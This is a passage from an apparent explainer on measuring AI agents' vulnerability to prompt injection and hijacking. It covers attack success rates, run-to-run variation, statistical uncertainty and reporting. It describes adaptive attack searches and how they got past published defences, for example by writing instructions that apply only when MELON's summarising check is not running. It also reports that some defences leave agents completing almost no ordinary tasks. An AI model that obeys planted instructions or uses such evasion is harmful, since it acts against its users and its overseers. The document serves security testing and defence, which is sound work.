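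REDAgentBench may have left some cases out of one of its attack success rates. Vaughan's summary lists 1,014 harmful executions on the Codex harness and 1,001 on OpenClaw with the same model, but gives OpenClaw the higher rate, 66.6% compared with 61.1%. The Codex rate roughly matches the full set of 1,661 cases, while the OpenClaw rate matches a total of about 1,503. Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, about 158 OpenClaw cases are missing from the denominator. Counting them as failed attacks would lower OpenClaw's rate to 60.3% and rank it as slightly safer than Codex.

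### Whether the user's task still gets done

The tester needs to measure task success under attack as well as benign task success. An assistant that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious email might have an attack success rate of zero and complete 90% of ordinary tasks when there are no attacks. But if it completes only 5% of them under attack, anyone can stop the company's supplier payments by sending one suspicious email.

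Completing the user's task doesn't show that a run was safe, either. *ActBench* (2026) is built around agents that may finish benign work while disclosing protected data or making unauthorised changes. The tester should therefore record both results for every attacked run, as in this invented example of 100 runs:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 55 | 25 |
| User's task not completed | 15 | 5 |

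Here the ASR is 30% and task success under attack is 80%, but the assistant completed its task safely in only 55 of the 100 runs. That number can't be worked out from the two percentages, which are consistent with anything from 50 to 70 safely completed runs.

DTap and OpenART both measure success on ordinary tasks without an attack, so their main results don't show how much work an attack disrupts. AgentDojo's two state checks can distinguish all four combinations of task success or failure and attack success or failure.

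## Repeating a test and reporting the uncertainty

Even with a perfect judge, the office assistant might pay the fraudster in one run and refuse in the next, with the same email in the same restored mailbox. A tester who ran the attack only once would report whichever result came up. Repeating the test shows how much the result varies by chance, as long as the tester knows what could have varied and counts the repeats correctly.

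### How much identical runs differ

Most of the evidence on how much scores vary between repeated runs comes from tests of ability, not security. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gave agents 500 programming tasks and ran the whole test ten times in each of 12 configurations, 60,000 runs in total. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across configurations, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Many security tests are much smaller. With 40 tasks and the same randomness per task, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 × √(500/40), or 5.3 points.

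An agent's overall score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary a lot. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's scores across five identical runs had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point quality index. Yet the agent passed 15 of the 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

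Rankings are fairly stable when the agents' scores are far apart. In all three rounds of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), the same agents came first, second and last, and only agents with similar scores swapped places. The average scores ranged from 11.8% to 35.8%.

Close comparisons are much less reliable. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked three coding agents, each with two models, to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

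### Where the differences come from

| Source | How it shows | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model chooses different words, then different tool calls | Keep the deployed settings and repeat the run |
| Numerical differences in model serving | Runs diverge even with random sampling switched off | Record hardware and precision where possible, and repeat |
| Silent model or harness updates | Results shift from one date to another | Fix versions and rerun some reference tasks at the start and end |
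| Changing websites and tools | A page moves or a tool's description changes | Use snapshots and log what the agent received |
| Timing and outages | Runs stop early or return errors | Log errors and decide in advance when to rerun |
| The attacker's randomness | Two searches find different attacks | Repeat the whole search |
| The judge | One trajectory gets two different verdicts | Judge a sample of stored trajectories several times |

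A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses each token. At temperature 0 it always chooses the most probable token (greedy decoding), so identical prompts should produce identical text.

In practice they often don't. In *WatchPoint* (2026), two temperature-0 runs of a web-development agent gave opposite results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%).

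One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Models do millions of such additions, so the order of the additions can change a token's probability slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that can change which one ranks higher.

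Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the changing order of additions mainly to server load. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order. The office assistant's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same model at that moment. The same calculation on the same batch normally gives exactly the same result, so the cause is usually not the one many engineers had blamed, which was processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

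In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers. On a larger set of maths problems, the standard deviation with the 16-bit format was only 1.04 points. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single greedy run, but a company that rents a model through an API usually can't choose the number format.

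Small differences between an agent's runs grow because each action affects what the agent reads next. In one temperature-0 example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

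Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the agent being tested. One model solved 31.4% of the programming tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0, and the variation between runs didn't shrink. If the deployed office assistant samples at random, the tester should keep the assistant's usual settings and repeat the test.

Hosted models can also change without notice. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names, but had no record of which build the provider was serving. A tester comparing two assistants should therefore alternate between them, because testing one this week and the other next week could make a provider's update look like a difference between the assistants.

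API failures can be mistaken for safety refusals when an agent test is scored. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each as attackers against the same deliberately vulnerable server. An earlier draft of the paper counted some runs as safety refusals, but the full logs showed that they were API failures.

Adaptive attackers add randomness of their own. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports three repeats of attacks in which a language model converses with the target. Across six combinations of model and scenario type, the standard deviation of the ASR ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The published rates are consistent with groups of only ten and six tasks, where one changed outcome moves the ASR by 10 or 17 points. The paper says that its full set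 of 320 tasks per model keeps the totals stable, but this doesn't help a reader who wants the rate for one scenario type.

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same attack. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested chatbot attacks and asked a model judge for ten verdicts on each. Counting an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful" lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict. When the judge ran at temperature 0, its ten verdicts always agreed.

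Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success, but requiring ten verdicts in a row to find harm can understate it. If a judge recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time, ten independent verdicts will all be right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A majority vote of five such verdicts would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Replaying, rerunning and reproducing

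People use "reproducible" for several different checks on a security test.

Replaying a recorded attack means restoring the environment and giving the agent the same malicious text. It shows whether a known weakness is still there, for example after the company has installed a fix. If the attack fails once, that is weak evidence that the weakness is gone, because an attack that works 30% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt. The tester can also replay the agent's recorded tool calls without running the model, to check that the environment and state check still give the same result.

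Rerunning the search means starting the attacker again with the same goal and budget. The attacker may find a different attack or none at all. DREAM's planner and simulated environments both rely on language models, so an early difference in their outputs can change the rest of the search. The first attack may still work even if the second search fails, and checking this requires replaying that attack.

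Reproducing a conclusion in another laboratory means testing the same claim with new tasks, software or attacks. If the claim is that one assistant is easier to hijack than another, the second laboratory reproduces it by finding the same assistant easier to hijack, even if its ASRs differ from the first laboratory's.

A conclusion can be wrong even when the numbers behind it are correct. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a chatbot study that had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the rival got one response. The study had also concluded that some sampling settings made models more vulnerable. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at most settings,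 while the chance of at least one success among many responses rose.

They needed new experiments because the saved data wasn't detailed enough to settle the question. What a tester should store depends on the check that somebody may want to make later:

| Item | To replay an attack | To rerun the search | To reproduce the conclusion elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact versions and settings | The same, plus the attacker's model | Enough detail to choose comparable systems |
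| Environment | Snapshot from just before the attack | Starting snapshot for each goal | A description, since a new environment is a stronger check |
| Attack sequence | Every planted message and file, in order | Earlier attacks, for comparison | Examples that show what counted as an attack |
| Seeds | The agent's, if the provider accepts them | The agent's and attacker's | Not needed |
| Budget | Number of replays | Attempts, feedback and stopping rule | The same definition of an attempt |
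| Judge | Exact program, or model and prompt | The same, plus any judge that guided the attacker | Written definition of success and known error rates |
| Full trajectories | To find where the new run departs | To compare failures as well as successes | To recalculate the results under another definition |

A seed is a number that makes a program repeat the same "random" choices. It doesn't guarantee the same run, because rounding can still differ and a hosted model may have changed.

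Keeping trajectories matters because testers often discover problems after the test. Erdem's corrected refusals are one example. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by examining the delivered code, since the scores alone would not have revealed them.

### How much a result can establish

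Suppose the office assistant resists all of 300 independent attacks. If the true ASR were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is above about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the ASR is at most about 1%.

If no attack succeeds in any run, the upper 95% confidence limit on the attack success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Thirty runs without a successful attack therefore rule out only rates above about 10%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. The limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

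Comparing two agents takes more data than many people expect. In the strongest comparison in the PIPETTE study, one trained copy of a model was hijacked in 19 of 40 cases and the other in 11, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the two copies had faced separate, independent samples of cases, the standard error would be

√(0.475 × 0.525/40 + 0.275 × 0.725/40) = 0.106

and the 95% interval would be 20 ± 1.96 × 10.6 points, or roughly −1 to 41. The data would be consistent with no difference at all and also with a very large one.

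But both copies faced the same 40 cases, so the tester should compare them case by case. Cases in which both copies resisted, or both were hijacked, don't favour either one. Let *b* be the number of cases in which only the first copy was hijacked and *c* the number in which only the second was. The difference is (*b* − *c*)/40, and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/40) / 40

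The totals of 19 and 11 tell us that *b* − *c* is 8, but not what *b* and *c* are. These are some of the possibilities:

| Only the first copy hijacked | Only the second copy hijacked | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 to 32 points |
| 14 | 6 | −1 to 41 points |
| 19 | 11 | −6 to 46 points |

In the first row, the same copy does better in every case where the two differ. If the copies were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, compared with about 20% for the split in the last row. The two totals alone don't show this difference, so testers should publish the result for each case. Even a clear result would apply only to these two copies. To conclude that one training method is better, researchers would need to train several copies with each method.

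More runs don't correct a biased judge. If the judge correctly flags a share *T* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *F* of failures, the expected ASR is

*T*α + *F*(1 − α)

where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. Thousands of runs would only make this false difference look more certain.

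### Repeated attempts and clustered runs

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At 10% per attempt, 25 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 92.8%. This assumes that every task has the same 10% risk. An average ASR of 10% could also come from a few tasks that always fail and many that never do:

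| Risk on each task | ASR with one attempt | Tasks with at least one success in 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 92.8% |
| 20% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% | 49.8% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% |

Running each task only once can't show which of these cases applies. The cases also need different remedies. In the last row, the company could fix the few tasks that always fail, but in the first row, an attacker who kept trying would succeed on almost any task.

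This explains what Chouldechova and colleagues found when they varied a chatbot's sampling settings. At higher temperatures, more prompts went from almost no risk to a small risk, which made little difference for a single response but a large difference over many. In another experiment, they sent each of a set of unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best attack method on this model, using about 50 attempts and a different judge. Repeating a plain request may therefore work about as well as a sophisticated attack.

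The tester can estimate the effect of repeated attempts directly from stored runs. If *c* of *n* independent runs on a task ended in a successful attack, the estimated chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With two successes in ten runs, the estimate for three attempts is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The tester calculates this for each task and then averages. Researchers call this measure pass@k.

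A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, reports it alongside the ASR. Readers need to check whether "success" means that the attacker won or that the agent resisted. The choice of measure can change the reported score a lot. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests planning problems rather than attacks, an agent solved 47 of 107 tasks (44%) at least once in three runs but only 14 (13%) in all three.

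These formulas do not apply to an adaptive attacker's successive attempts, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. The whole search counts as one observation, even if it contains ten runs.

Repeated runs of one task also tend to have similar results, which statisticians call clustering. Ten runs with the same invoice reveal less about the assistant's other work than one run with each of ten different invoices. If every task has *m* runs, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

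1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. With five runs on each of 40 tasks and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The 200 runs are then worth about 67 independent ones.

The same problem affects the upper limit on the attack success rate when no attack succeeds. If 300 runs came from 20 tasks with 15 repeats each, and repeats of a task always agreed, the tester would have only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 14% instead of 1%.

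Erdem's experiment is an extreme case, because all 400 runs attacked one server. Claude fully exploited it in 61 of 100 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56. Even if we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −9 to 19 points. The data also can't show how the models would rank against a different server.

A simple way to handle clustering is to resample whole tasks, a method called the bootstrap. The tester draws 40 tasks at random from the 40 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the ASR from all the runs of each task drawn. After doing this thousands of times, the tester uses the middle 95% of the ASRs as the interval. *MemForm* (2026), a test of attacks on agents' memory, used this method and kept all the queries from each case together.

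### How many runs to buy

The right split between tasks and repeats depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on similar questions in general. The two need different estimates of uncertainty, and NIST, which published the report, notes that evaluators often don't specify which one they mean.

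Suppose the tester can afford 200 independent runs, the true ASR is 30%, and ρ is 0.5. These are the approximate 95% margins:

| Tasks × runs per task | Margin for these exact tasks | Margin for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | ±4.5 points | ±6.4 points |
| 100 × 2 | ±4.5 points | ±7.8 points |
| 40 × 5 | ±4.5 points | ±11.0 points |
| 20 × 10 | ±4.5 points | ±14.9 points |

For a general estimate, money is better spent on new tasks than on repeats. But with one run per task, the tester can't measure how much the results vary on each task or what repeated attempts would achieve. The tester therefore needs to repeat at least a sample of the tasks.

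New tasks also cost more than new runs. To get the most precise general estimate for a given sum, the number of runs per task should be about

√[(cost of a task / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a task costs $200 to write and check and $8 each time it is run, and ρ is 0.5, five runs per task is best. The tester usually doesn't know ρ in advance, but a pilot with 20 tasks and five runs of each would give a rough estimate.

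Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a simple rule for comparing two agents. The number of independent observations per agent should be about

16 × variance / gap²

where the gap is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For ASRs near 30% and 20%, the average variance is 0.185, so the tester needs about 300 observations per agent. The difference between 19 and 11 hijacked cases out of 40 would have needed about 90 cases per copy. Using the same tasks for both agents can reduce these numbers if the agents tend to find the same tasks easy or hard.

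Adaptive tests need more runs than fixed ones to reach the same precision. With 200 runs, a tester gets 200 observations of a fixed attack, but only 20 adaptive searches of ten attempts each. With 20 goals and a success rate near 45%, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Adaptive tests are good at finding weaknesses, but a company that wants to rank two similar assistants may have to replay stored attacks or run many more searches.

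### A reporting checklist

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance that covers agents as well as models. The draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. A security report also has to describe the attacker. For the office assistant, a complete report could contain these items, with invented results:

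| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and attacker | Can an outsider who sends emails and invitations get a payment? |
| Versions and dates | Exact model, harness and settings, with all runs between 1 and 4 March |
| Environment | Stored snapshot, no internet access, full reset before every run |
| Attacker's resources | Named model and version; sees only whether money arrived; up to ten attempts per search |
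| What was counted | 20 goals with three searches each, making 60 searches and 431 runs |
| Main result | Theft in 26 of 60 searches (43%), with a 95% interval of 24% to 62% that treats each goal as a cluster |
| First attempts | Theft in 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Variation between searches | 9, 7 and 10 goals reached; six goals reached every time and 12 at least once |
| Ordinary work | 57 of 60 runs completed without an attack; 352 of 431 completed safely under attack |
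| Judge | State check of the payment log; a person agreed on all 26 thefts and 50 randomly chosen failures |
| Errors and exclusions | Seven further runs ended in API errors, and the tester repeated them under a rule set in advance |
| Stored material | Snapshots, attacks, seeds, judge, trajectories and the result for each goal |
| Not covered | Dishonest employees, stolen passwords and attacks that need memory to persist between runs |

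## What dynamic tests add to fixed test sets

A tester could complete every item on that checklist using only attacks copied from an old benchmark. This would give a precise ASR for those attacks but wouldn't show how well the office assistant resists a fraudster who writes new ones. Several teams have measured the difference by testing an agent with known attacks and then with attacks developed for it.

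### Old and new attacks on the same agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST then known as the US AI Safety Institute, published such a comparison, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, in January 2025. It tested an AgentDojo agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks and did much better against known attacks than the version it replaced.

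CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on randomly selected user tasks from AgentDojo's workspace and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

Setting tasks aside to test attacks on matters because an attack may work only by exploiting a detail of one request, such as a file name. The new attacks worked on requests that the team hadn't used to develop them, and also in AgentDojo's Slack, travel and banking settings. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without knowing much about the environment they attack.

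The experiment covers a single model that is now two years old, so 81% isn't an estimate for current agents. CAISI reported only the strongest attack from each group, and choosing an attack after seeing the results can slightly overstate how well it works, but that can't explain a gap of 70 points. It is less clear whether the new attacks were better in general or only against this model. Testing them on the previous version of Sonnet would have helped to answer that.

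CAISI tested repeated attempts separately, using five attacker goals. These ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and allowing 25 attempts raised this to 80%. This modest rise suggests that some cases were much harder than others. The 80% and the earlier 81% come from different sets of tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

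ASR also varied widely between the goals, which the average doesn't show. Attempts to make the agent download and run a malicious program often worked, while attempts to steal files rarely did. CAISI points out that file theft is serious enough to guard against even when its ASR is low.

### Defences that had passed fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some for chatbots and others for agents. The original papers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero for most of them. For each defence, the team chose the attack method it thought most likely to work. The methods included reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggests the changes, and an online competition with over 500 human participants. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws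 in the scoring.

Two of the defences change the agent's prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside data, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had attack success rates (ASRs) as low as 1% against these defences, while the genetic search had an ASR above 95% against both. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to follow the user instead of instructions in outside data, the ASR rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the search.

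A defence called MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the office assistant makes the same payment when asked only for a summary, the instruction to pay probably came from the tools' text, so MELON flags the payment. The genetic search got past MELON in 76% of cases without any information about how MELON worked. When the attacking model had information about the design, it wrote instructions that applied only if the agent wasn't summarising, and the ASR rose to 95%.

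Knowing the design therefore added 19 points against MELON. For defences that change the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and those that worked without it. These attacks were simply better than AgentDojo's standard ones, and the defences did little to stop them.

These attackers had more resources than many real ones. The search used against filters that screen text for planted instructions, for example, had access to the filters' confidence scores. The team also did not tightly limit computing power, because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, regardless of effort. It argues that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

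That is a fair standard for a claim of robustness, but a company also needs to know how much effort an attack takes. A filter that forces a fraudster to send 500 emails instead of one may be worth having, especially if someone notices the failed attempts. An ASR measured with an unlimited budget would not reflect that benefit. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

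The attacker in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has far fewer resources. It has no information about which defence the agent uses, only how often an attack succeeds. It plants one piece of text that the agent will read while handling several different requests. If the text hijacks the agent in three of eight requests, it scores 3. A language model is given the ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why some did better and writes one new version. This repeats for a small, fixed number of rounds.

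Even this attacker found weaknesses that the fixed attacks had missed. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise planted instructions, blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo's attacks raised the ASR to 28.0%. Five defences had kept the ASR of the fixed attacks near zero on this agent. AutoDojo found successful attacks against all of them except Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call.

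### The same attack in a harder environment

A tester can also keep the same attack and make the agent's task harder. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 user tasks about shopping, software projects and daily life, and combined them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases. The tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo.

AgentDyn's tasks are also less predictable. An agent may find that it has to log in before buying something, and then that it needs a one-time code from the user's email. It can't plan these steps from the request alone, and some of the instructions it finds along the way are legitimate. By the team's count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in this way. AgentDyn is dynamic in that the agent has to change its plan as it works, but the benchmark's tasks and attack are fixed in advance.

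These are some of the results for GPT-4o, using one standard attack from AgentDojo:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
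| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data. This works well in AgentDojo, where the agent can usually plan the whole task at the start. In AgentDyn, the program can't adapt to what the agent finds, so the agent completes no tasks, though no attacks succeed either. PIGuard blocks both helpful and malicious instructions because it can't reliably tell them apart.

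Progent withstood AutoDojo's attacks on GPT-4o-mini, so a tester who looked only at adaptive attacks might have recommended it. But in AgentDyn, GPT-4o could complete only about four of the 60 tasks with Progent in place. A company therefore needs to test its defences both against new attacks and on realistic work, because either test alone can make a poor defence look good.

Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because otherwise they would often stop and wait. If the office assistant normally asks before it pays anyone, these results don't describe it well. It might complete more work with the user's help, and the user might stop some attacks.

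Meta SecAlign offered the best compromise, completing 55.0% of ordinary tasks with an ASR of 9.0%. Its ASR on AgentDojo was 1.9%, so the harder environment added about seven percentage points. Nasr and colleagues added 94 points on AgentDojo itself by searching for better attacks. For this defence, the quality of the attack mattered far more than the difficulty of the environment. The two may also reinforce each other, as in OpenART, where the full search had a larger advantage over simpler attacks in more complex scenarios.

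ASRs also depend on how precisely users state their requests. Ma and colleagues found much higher ASRs when the user left the agent to do whatever an email or file said than when the user named the action, even if the agent had to look up the details. The user names an action in "pay this week's supplier invoices" but not in "deal with my inbox". Two fixed test sets could therefore give different ASRs for the same agent and attack because one has more open-ended requests.

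### Measuring each cause of the gap

The gap between a fixed test and an adaptive one can come from better attacks, more attempts or feedback from the target. To find out how much each contributes, the tester can add them one at a time. Here are some invented results for the office assistant, with 100 goals and a full reset between attempts:

| Attacker | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| One well-known attack, tried once | 5% |
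| The same attack, tried ten times | 9% |
| Ten new attacks, written without seeing the assistant's responses | 24% |
| Ten attacks, each revised after the last one failed | 40% |

Repeating the old attack adds only four points. Writing new attacks adds another 15, and learning from the assistant's responses adds 16 more. A tester who ran only the first and last of these tests might credit all 35 points to adaptation, though it added only 16. DREAM's comparison with an assumed baseline can't separate these causes either.

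The tester could replay the 40 successful attacks on another company's assistant to see whether they are fitted to this one. If 30 also worked there, they would probably exploit a weakness that many agents share. If only three worked, the search would have found a weakness specific to the first assistant. The tester could also run all four attackers on harder tasks to measure the effect of the environment.

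### Why the result is a lower bound

If a search reaches 40 of 100 goals, a better attacker might reach some of the other 60, and so might the same attacker with more attempts. The ASR against PIGuard was zero with fixed attacks and 28.0% with AutoDojo's small budget. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% with a stronger search that had access to PIGuard's confidence score. The agents and test conditions weren't all the same, so the three figures don't measure the exact effect of a stronger attacker, but anyone who had stopped at the first or second result would have overestimated PIGuard's security.

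The choice of search method can affect the attack success rate (ASR) even when the whole process is automated. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* reports that its own search method, TrajRed, reached an ASR of 77.1% in AgentDojo's Slack setting, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automated method.

People can find attacks that automated searches miss. On a selection of the cases in Nasr and colleagues' study, the genetic search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Successful attacks therefore existed in the 31% of cases where the search failed. However, a case counted as broken if anyone in a large group broke it, so the result doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search.

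Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust. At most, a tester can report that a serious attempt to break it failed. The attempt also has to come after the defence is in place. The TrajRed paper presents a guard, TrajGuard, that learns from TrajRed's successful attacks and reduces its attack success rate to 0.0%. This result would be much stronger evidence if TrajRed had searched for attacks again with the guard running than if it had only reused its earlier ones.

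A dynamic ASR is a lower bound only for attackers with at least the same access, in the same environment. It can overstate the risk from ordinary criminals, who see less of the assistant and may have to get past a spam filter. Chance and errors in judging whether attacks succeeded can also inflate the ASR.

### Why it is hard to rank two agents

An attack search gives only a lower bound on an agent's weakness, so results for two agents can't be compared directly. Suppose separate searches reach 30 of 100 attack goals on assistant A and 45 on assistant B. B may be easier to attack, or the search on B may have found an effective trick early while the search on A missed a similar one. Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to compare their attack success rates across defences, because they used different tasks and chose the attack to suit each defence.

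It helps to give both searches the same attacking model and budget, and to repeat them. The tester can also try each assistant's attacks on the other, and findings from a public competition suggest how to interpret the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. In later tests, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

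Suppose the exchange between the two assistants gives these invented results:

| Attacks developed against | Goals reached on A | Goals reached on B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 30 | 24 |
| Assistant B | 8 | 45 |

When 30 attacks that had beaten A were tried on B, 24 worked (80%). When 45 attacks that had beaten B were tried on A, only eight worked (18%). This matches the pattern in the competition and supports the view that A is more robust. If hardly any attacks had worked on both, the two assistants would have different weaknesses, and their ranking would depend on which attacks criminals used.

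### Freezing what a search finds

Exchanging attacks requires a separate search against each agent, so the work grows with the number of agents. A common compromise is to search against one stand-in agent and replay the successful attacks on every agent. DTap does this, using GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's Agents SDK as the stand-in.

A frozen set like this is easy to rerun and compare, and its attacks are much stronger than a few standard templates, but it can't adapt to the agent being tested. Each attack had beaten the GPT-5.1 agent at least once, yet only 46.7% of the indirect ones worked on GPT-5.2 with the same harness, and 40.0% on GPT-5.4. Some of the drop may be real progress, but some may come from attacks that had succeeded by luck the first time or that relied on a quirk of GPT-5.1. A new search for attacks against GPT-5.4 would show how much of the risk remained.

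The choice of stand-in can also favour some agents over others. Attacks that exploit GPT-5.1's weaknesses may miss those of a Claude model, so Claude Code's ASR in DTap may be low partly because the attacks were written for a different model. This bias can't fully explain the ranking, because Gemini-3-Pro on Google's harness had a higher indirect ASR than any of the OpenAI models.

AutoRedClaw's frozen set, RedClaw-Bench, raises the same question. It has 330 cases: 30 for each of ten combinations of attack stage and target file, plus 30 ordinary indirect attacks that work within one session. DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated the cases and also served as the agent for the trial runs, on the OpenClaw harness. These are the ASRs on OpenClaw for the cases that involve saved files:

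| Model | Getting malicious content into the files | Causing harm once it is there |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.7% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.7% | 72.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest ASR in both columns. This may be because the trial runs selected attacks that worked well against it, or because it is easier to attack in general. In DTap, it also had the highest indirect ASR of the three models on OpenClaw, even though those attacks came from a search against GPT-5.1. Building a second set with Claude as the stand-in and comparing the rankings would help separate the two explanations.

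DeepSeek's results also show why one success doesn't prove that an attack is reliable. If every case had beaten this agent in a trial run and results didn't vary between runs, its ASR in the later test would have been 100%. It was 81.3% and 90.7%. Requiring an attack to succeed in, say, three of five runs before it enters the set would remove many that succeeded by chance.

AutoRedClaw argues that RedClaw-Bench is a stronger test than DTap because the attack success rate (ASR) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 25.2% to 62.0%, but most of that rise seems to come from a change of harness. The 25.2% matches DTap's published result on the Claude Code harness, while the 62.0% comes from OpenClaw. On Claude Code, the ASRs for RedClaw-Bench's two stages were 26.7% and 21.7%, about the same as DTap's.

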